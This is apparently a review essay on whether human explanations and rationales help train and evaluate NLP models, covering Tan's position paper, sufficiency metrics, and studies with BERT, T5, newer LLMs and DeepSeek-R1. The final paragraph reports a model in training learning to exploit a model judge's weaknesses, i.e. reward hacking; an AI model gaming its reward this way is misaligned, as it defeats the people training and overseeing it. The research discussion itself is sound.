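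Tan cites Nisbett and Wilson but does not discuss this reply. The fame of their article may make the matter look more settled than it was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but knew of no experimental research programme continuing its work.

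### Explanations of wrong labels

People also explain labels that are wrong, and they explain their answers on tasks they do badly. In the stocking experiment, for example, people gave reasons for their choice even though no pair was better than the others. Tan infers that researchers should be sceptical about using human explanations to train models or as ground truth.

This shows that a label can have an explanation and still be wrong, but it doesn't show that explanations of correct labels are unsound.

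How sceptical to be depends on how often people explain wrong labels convincingly. Suppose that 80% of labels are correct, and that readers are convinced by 90% of the explanations for correct labels and 60% of those for wrong ones. The probability that a label with a convincing explanation is correct is then:

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

The explanation has raised the probability modestly, from 80% to 86%. If 90% of the explanations for wrong labels convinced readers too, it would stay at 80%. We can't tell which case holds from Tan's observation, because it shows only that people can explain wrong labels, not how convincing those explanations are.

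### Steps left out

Tan's last point applies even when people understand a label and explain it honestly. Nobody starts from a set of axioms and writes out every deduction. A fuller version of Tan's explanation in the album example would need at least these steps:

1. A year is a period on the calendar, and 1997 is a year.
2. July 1, 1997 is a day in that year.
3. Anything that happens on a day in a given year happens in that year.
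4. The *No Way Out* in the claim is the album, not the 1987 film of the same name.
5. An album's year of release is the year in which it first came out, so it has only one.

The reader also needs rules of logic, for example to replace "It" with "*No Way Out*" and to apply the third step to this particular day. Writing those rules down would still leave the explanation incomplete, because the reader would need a further rule for applying them.

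By this standard every explanation is incomplete, so incompleteness alone doesn't make one bad. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation to argue that choosing what to leave out is a critical part of explaining well. Telling people something they already understand may wrongly suggest that they don't.

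Two of Tan's examples from e-SNLI have more serious faults. In one, the premise is that men in green hats "appear to be attending a gay pride festival" and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The worker's explanation is "The men are attending the festival." This repeats the hypothesis and skips the one step that a reader might question, from "appear to be attending" to "are attending".

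In the other, the premise describes "Several bikers on a stone road, with spectators watching", and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker wrote that the spectators' presence "implies there is a bike competition". This doesn't explain the label, though it may be a reasonable guess about the scene, because a competition does not have to take place on a stone road. The worker could simply have written that the premise says the bikers are on a stone road.

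Tan treats repeating the hypothesis as a natural result of the incompleteness of explanations, but the repetition may have as much to do with how easy the item is. Under Ericsson and Simon's model, fluent readers probably make such an inference automatically and so have little to report. Neither example shows that the worker could not explain the label, since a careless worker, or one who saw nothing worth explaining, could have written the same sentences.

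In the abstract of the 2021 version, Tan doubted whether people can provide "useful" explanations in some tasks. The 2022 abstract replaces "useful" with "valid", a word already used in the main text of the earlier version. The change matters because an explanation can be valid without being useful, or useful without being valid. Validity depends on the explanation's reasoning, while usefulness has to be tested by using the explanation. An invalid explanation may help a researcher who wants to know why annotators misread a sentence, and a valid one may be useless to a model that can already make the inference.

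"Valid" also fits better with Tan's concession at the end of the argument that incomplete explanations can still be very useful for NLP. Tan asks researchers to study what people leave out and which parts of a mechanism stand out to them. In the album example, someone who explains what "It" refers to, but not that 1997 is a year, has shown which step they thought a reader might miss.

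## Whether human explanations help train and test models

Researchers can test the position paper's doubts about using human explanations as ground truth or supervision. They can give a model an explanation, or take it away, and see how its predictions change. Tan co-wrote two such studies with Samuel Carton, and both give a more mixed picture than the position paper does.

### Scoring human rationales

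If human rationales are the standard for judging a model's rationales, they should do well on the automatic measures that researchers apply to models. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this with two common measures:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full input) − p(rationale only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full input) − p(input without rationale))

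Here p is the probability that a model assigns to the label it predicts from the full input. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a review being negative. If that probability is 0.90 given only the marked words, sufficiency is 1 − (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.95. If it is 0.35 without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The marked words are nearly enough on their own, but the rest of the review also contains some evidence. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a good rationale should score high on both.

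Carton and colleagues evaluated human rationales from six datasets using four kinds of model. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was the most accurate. But on five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler methods.

This may partly result from how sufficiency is calculated. Suppose a model is 55% confident in one of two labels given the full text, but 45% confident in that label given only the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90, although the model's answer has changed. If its confidence instead falls from 99% to 80%, the answer stays the same but sufficiency is only 0.81. Similarly, on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85 for RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa answered more accurately from the rationales than from the full text.

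Some rationales do leave out information a model needs. For the claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the FEVER annotator omitted the album's title, so the model can't tell what "It was released" refers to, and sufficiency was 0.005. Tan's version of the evidence includes the sentence with the title, so the example in the position paper doesn't show this omission.

In other cases the metric is misleading. In one e-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked those two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned that the words conflict. The opposite error occurred with a harmless online comment, "makes sense . have a good one". The annotator had no attack to mark, and the empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 because the model predicts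 "no attack" even for a blank input.

Carton and colleagues correct the second error by comparing each rationale with an empty one:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty rationale) ÷ (1 − sufficiency of an empty rationale)

For the harmless comment, this gives (0.971 − 0.971) ÷ 0.029 = 0. The correction doesn't help in the example of the man on the couch, where the model lacks the necessary knowledge. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low score whether the problem lies with the annotator or the model.

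Newer models raise a further problem for treating human rationales as ground truth. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024, since revised), Brandl and Eberle had four open models mark the words that supported their own correct answers. They then masked words and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the words a model had chosen had at least as much effect as masking the words people had chosen, especially for the first 10% of words. A benchmark that rewards agreement with people could therefore give a lower score to the rationale that has more effect on the model's answer. Agreement with human rationales was also a poor guide to accuracy. On news articles about forced labour, Gemma 3 was the least accurate of the four models on average, but its rationales were among the closest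 to the human ones.

### Training on highlights

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied the use of human rationales as supervision. They first tested how much BERT, a language model from 2018, could gain from these rationales. On MultiRC, BERT answered 68.1% of questions correctly from the full passage and 73.9% from the human rationale alone. In one passage, Susan calls her five friends about her birthday party, and the text then describes which of them can come. BERT correctly answered how many people Susan called when it saw only the rationale, which left out most of those distracting details.

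BERT gave a wrong answer with about 26% of the rationales, and in 27% of those cases it would have answered correctly with the full passage. These figures imply that the rationales corrected about 13 answers in every 100 and made about 7 correct answers wrong.

Missing words did more damage than extra ones. When Carton and colleagues randomly deleted words from the MultiRC rationales, the advantage over the full passage disappeared once about 40% were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words hurt much less. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a rationale had to keep over 90% of its words to help at all. This gives a practical reason to care about the difference in wording that Tan noticed, whether annotators are told to mark "the most important" words or "ALL" of them. The difference probably matters less for film reviews, where human rationales are full of redundant words, according to the 2020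 study.

A deployed model has no human rationale to read, so it has to learn to find the important words itself. The obvious method is to train it to reproduce the human highlights word by word and then answer from those words alone. This lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.0% on MultiRC and from 89.7% to 87.8% on e-SNLI, but raised it slightly on FEVER. Some of the loss came from hiding the rest of the text, because models that selected rationales without human guidance also lost accuracy.

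Carton and colleagues got better results by penalising missed words more heavily, selecting whole sentences, and tagging important words instead of hiding the others. The best combination reached 71.2% on MultiRC, a gain of about 3 percentage points. The gain was 1.3 points on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, though the e-SNLI gain was not statistically significant. These are the best of 72 variants for MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 for e-SNLI, so they may slightly overstate the improvement.

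Carton and colleagues tried to improve the model further by having it learn only from helpful rationales, ignoring every one that led it to a wrong answer. This made almost no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, possibly because the model had fewer rationales to learn from.

### Explanations that give away the answer

The best evidence against Tan's scepticism comes from free-text explanations. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a 2019 language model, with and without these explanations on CoS-E and ECQA, two datasets of multiple-choice questions about common sense. Other researchers had criticised the CoS-E explanations as noisy. The table shows T5's accuracy.

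| How T5 used human explanations | CoS-E | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.695 | 0.572 | 0.907 |
| Read them in training and testing | 0.878 | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| Read them only in testing | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.676 |
| Learned to write them with its answers | 0.646 | 0.513 | not tested |

Giving models the explanations helped a great deal, even on CoS-E. Yao and colleagues conclude that explanations can benefit a model even if people consider them poor.

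But T5 was given an explanation of the question it had to answer, written by someone who knew the correct answer. Nobody has such an explanation for a new question. In ECQA, the explanation even covers each answer option, so T5's score of 0.989 probably reflects reading ability more than common sense.

An explanation can also give away the answer without containing any reasoning. The festival explanation from e-SNLI, for example, only repeated the hypothesis. A model trained on thousands of explanations could still learn that people tend to repeat the hypothesis when the label is entailment. The festival explanation would then be helpful by Yao and colleagues' measure without being valid.

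The third row of the table fits this account. Without special training, T5 benefited from the explanations on ECQA but did worse with them on CoS-E and e-SNLI. It might have benefited on those two datasets as well if their explanations just stated good reasons. Instead, it had to learn how to use them first, and a small amount of training was enough. Yao and colleagues infer that this training taught T5 to rely on the explanations but did not teach it the knowledge they contain. Models trained this way did worse than ordinary ones when the explanations were missing.

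This doesn't prove that T5 was relying on cues that gave away the label, since it could have been learning to follow sound reasoning in an unfamiliar format. The evidence for such cues is stronger with highlights. After training on e-SNLI highlights, BERT could predict the label from them almost perfectly, which Carton and colleagues attribute mainly to the different highlighting rules for each label.

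In the fourth row, T5 had to produce the explanation itself, which is closer to how people would use such a model. T5's accuracy fell on both datasets. Yao and colleagues suggest that writing explanations made the task harder without helping the model choose a label.

### Explanations as examples in a prompt

BERT, RoBERTa and T5 are older models that needed separate training for each task. Newer models can pick up a task from a few solved examples in a prompt. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to compare human explanations with explanations written by models. It cites Tan on the complications that different types of explanation cause.

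Each prompt contained six solved examples, chosen from questions the model had previously got wrong. Explanations accompanied only these examples, so they could not reveal the answer to the new question. This study therefore tests more fairly than the T5 study whether a model can learn something general from an explanation. The table gives the average accuracy of four models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B.

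| Explanations in the examples | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Written by people | 0.773 | 0.726 |
| Written by the model being tested | 0.753 | 0.711 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 0.799 | 0.701 |
| Written by o3-mini | 0.780 | 0.608 |

Human explanations made almost no difference. The test used only 310 ECQA questions and 168 e-SNLI pairs, so a gain of 0.002 on e-SNLI amounts to less than one additional correct answer. Most of the gaps are within the variation between runs. The clearest exception is the drop with o3-mini's explanations on e-SNLI, which shows that explanations from a capable model can hurt performance.

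Dhaini and colleagues also shuffled the explanations to pair them with the wrong examples. Shuffling human explanations changed accuracy on ECQA by only 0.002, which suggests that the models made little use of them. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell by 0.106, so the models evidently did use the explanations there, but correct ones still added little to what the models could learn from the labels.

Explanations were much more useful on some other tasks. Average accuracy at judging whether logical expressions are true or false rose from 0.671 to 0.900 with explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. These tasks had no human explanations, so the study can't show whether those would have helped as much. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a similar pattern in training, where rationales helped considerably on some difficult tasks but less on simpler ones, where they sometimes even distracted the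 model.

The effect can also depend on the model. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), which covers a classification task for experts, human rationales raised Claude Haiku 3's score by 18% but lowered the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7's score by 24%.

Dhaini and colleagues tested four models that are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, and they cite cost as one reason for the choice. Their results may not apply to models trained to reason at length before answering. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, consistently did worse when its prompt contained solved examples.

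### Reasoning learned without human demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also questions whether models should learn to reason from people at all. It argues that human-written reasoning is hard to collect in large amounts and introduces cognitive biases. It also argues that a model trained to imitate this reasoning can't discover better methods that people don't use, which limits its performance.

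They replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning. A program rewarded answers that were correct and in the required format, and the training compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

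Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that, ignoring format, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model then becomes more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

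During this training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternatives, although this stage of training included no examples of this. Its earlier training had included a great deal of human mathematics and code, so learning to reason still depended on human writing, though not on demonstrations written for the purpose.

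The 15.6% is the score before reinforcement learning, not the score of a similar model trained on human reasoning, so the rise alone doesn't show that human examples are worse. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. Only 20 examples from a reasoning model were enough to make an ordinary model reason at length. Examples by human annotators did not work as well, even after several rounds of editing.

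DeepSeek's explanation is that people's answers often leave out important parts of reasoning, such as reflecting on a step and checking it. This supports Tan's claim that human explanations are incomplete, and the warning against assuming that they make good supervision. But the explanation in the album example leaves out facts that every reader knows, whereas someone writing up a solution to a mathematics problem leaves out the false starts and the checking. The solution can be valid without them, so DeepSeek's results are not evidence that people can't explain their answers.

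They also have no bearing on whether highlights count as explanations or whether people can report why they made a judgement. Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee valid reasoning either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that text can help a model reach the right answer without reliably recording how the model got there. The difference between useful and valid explanations therefore applies to models as well as people.

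DeepSeek's method also needs a reliable way to check answers. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't judge an essay so easily. When the researchers used another model as the judge, the model in training could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. For tasks without a reliable check, *DeepSeek-R1* therefore still relied on data from human annotators and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.
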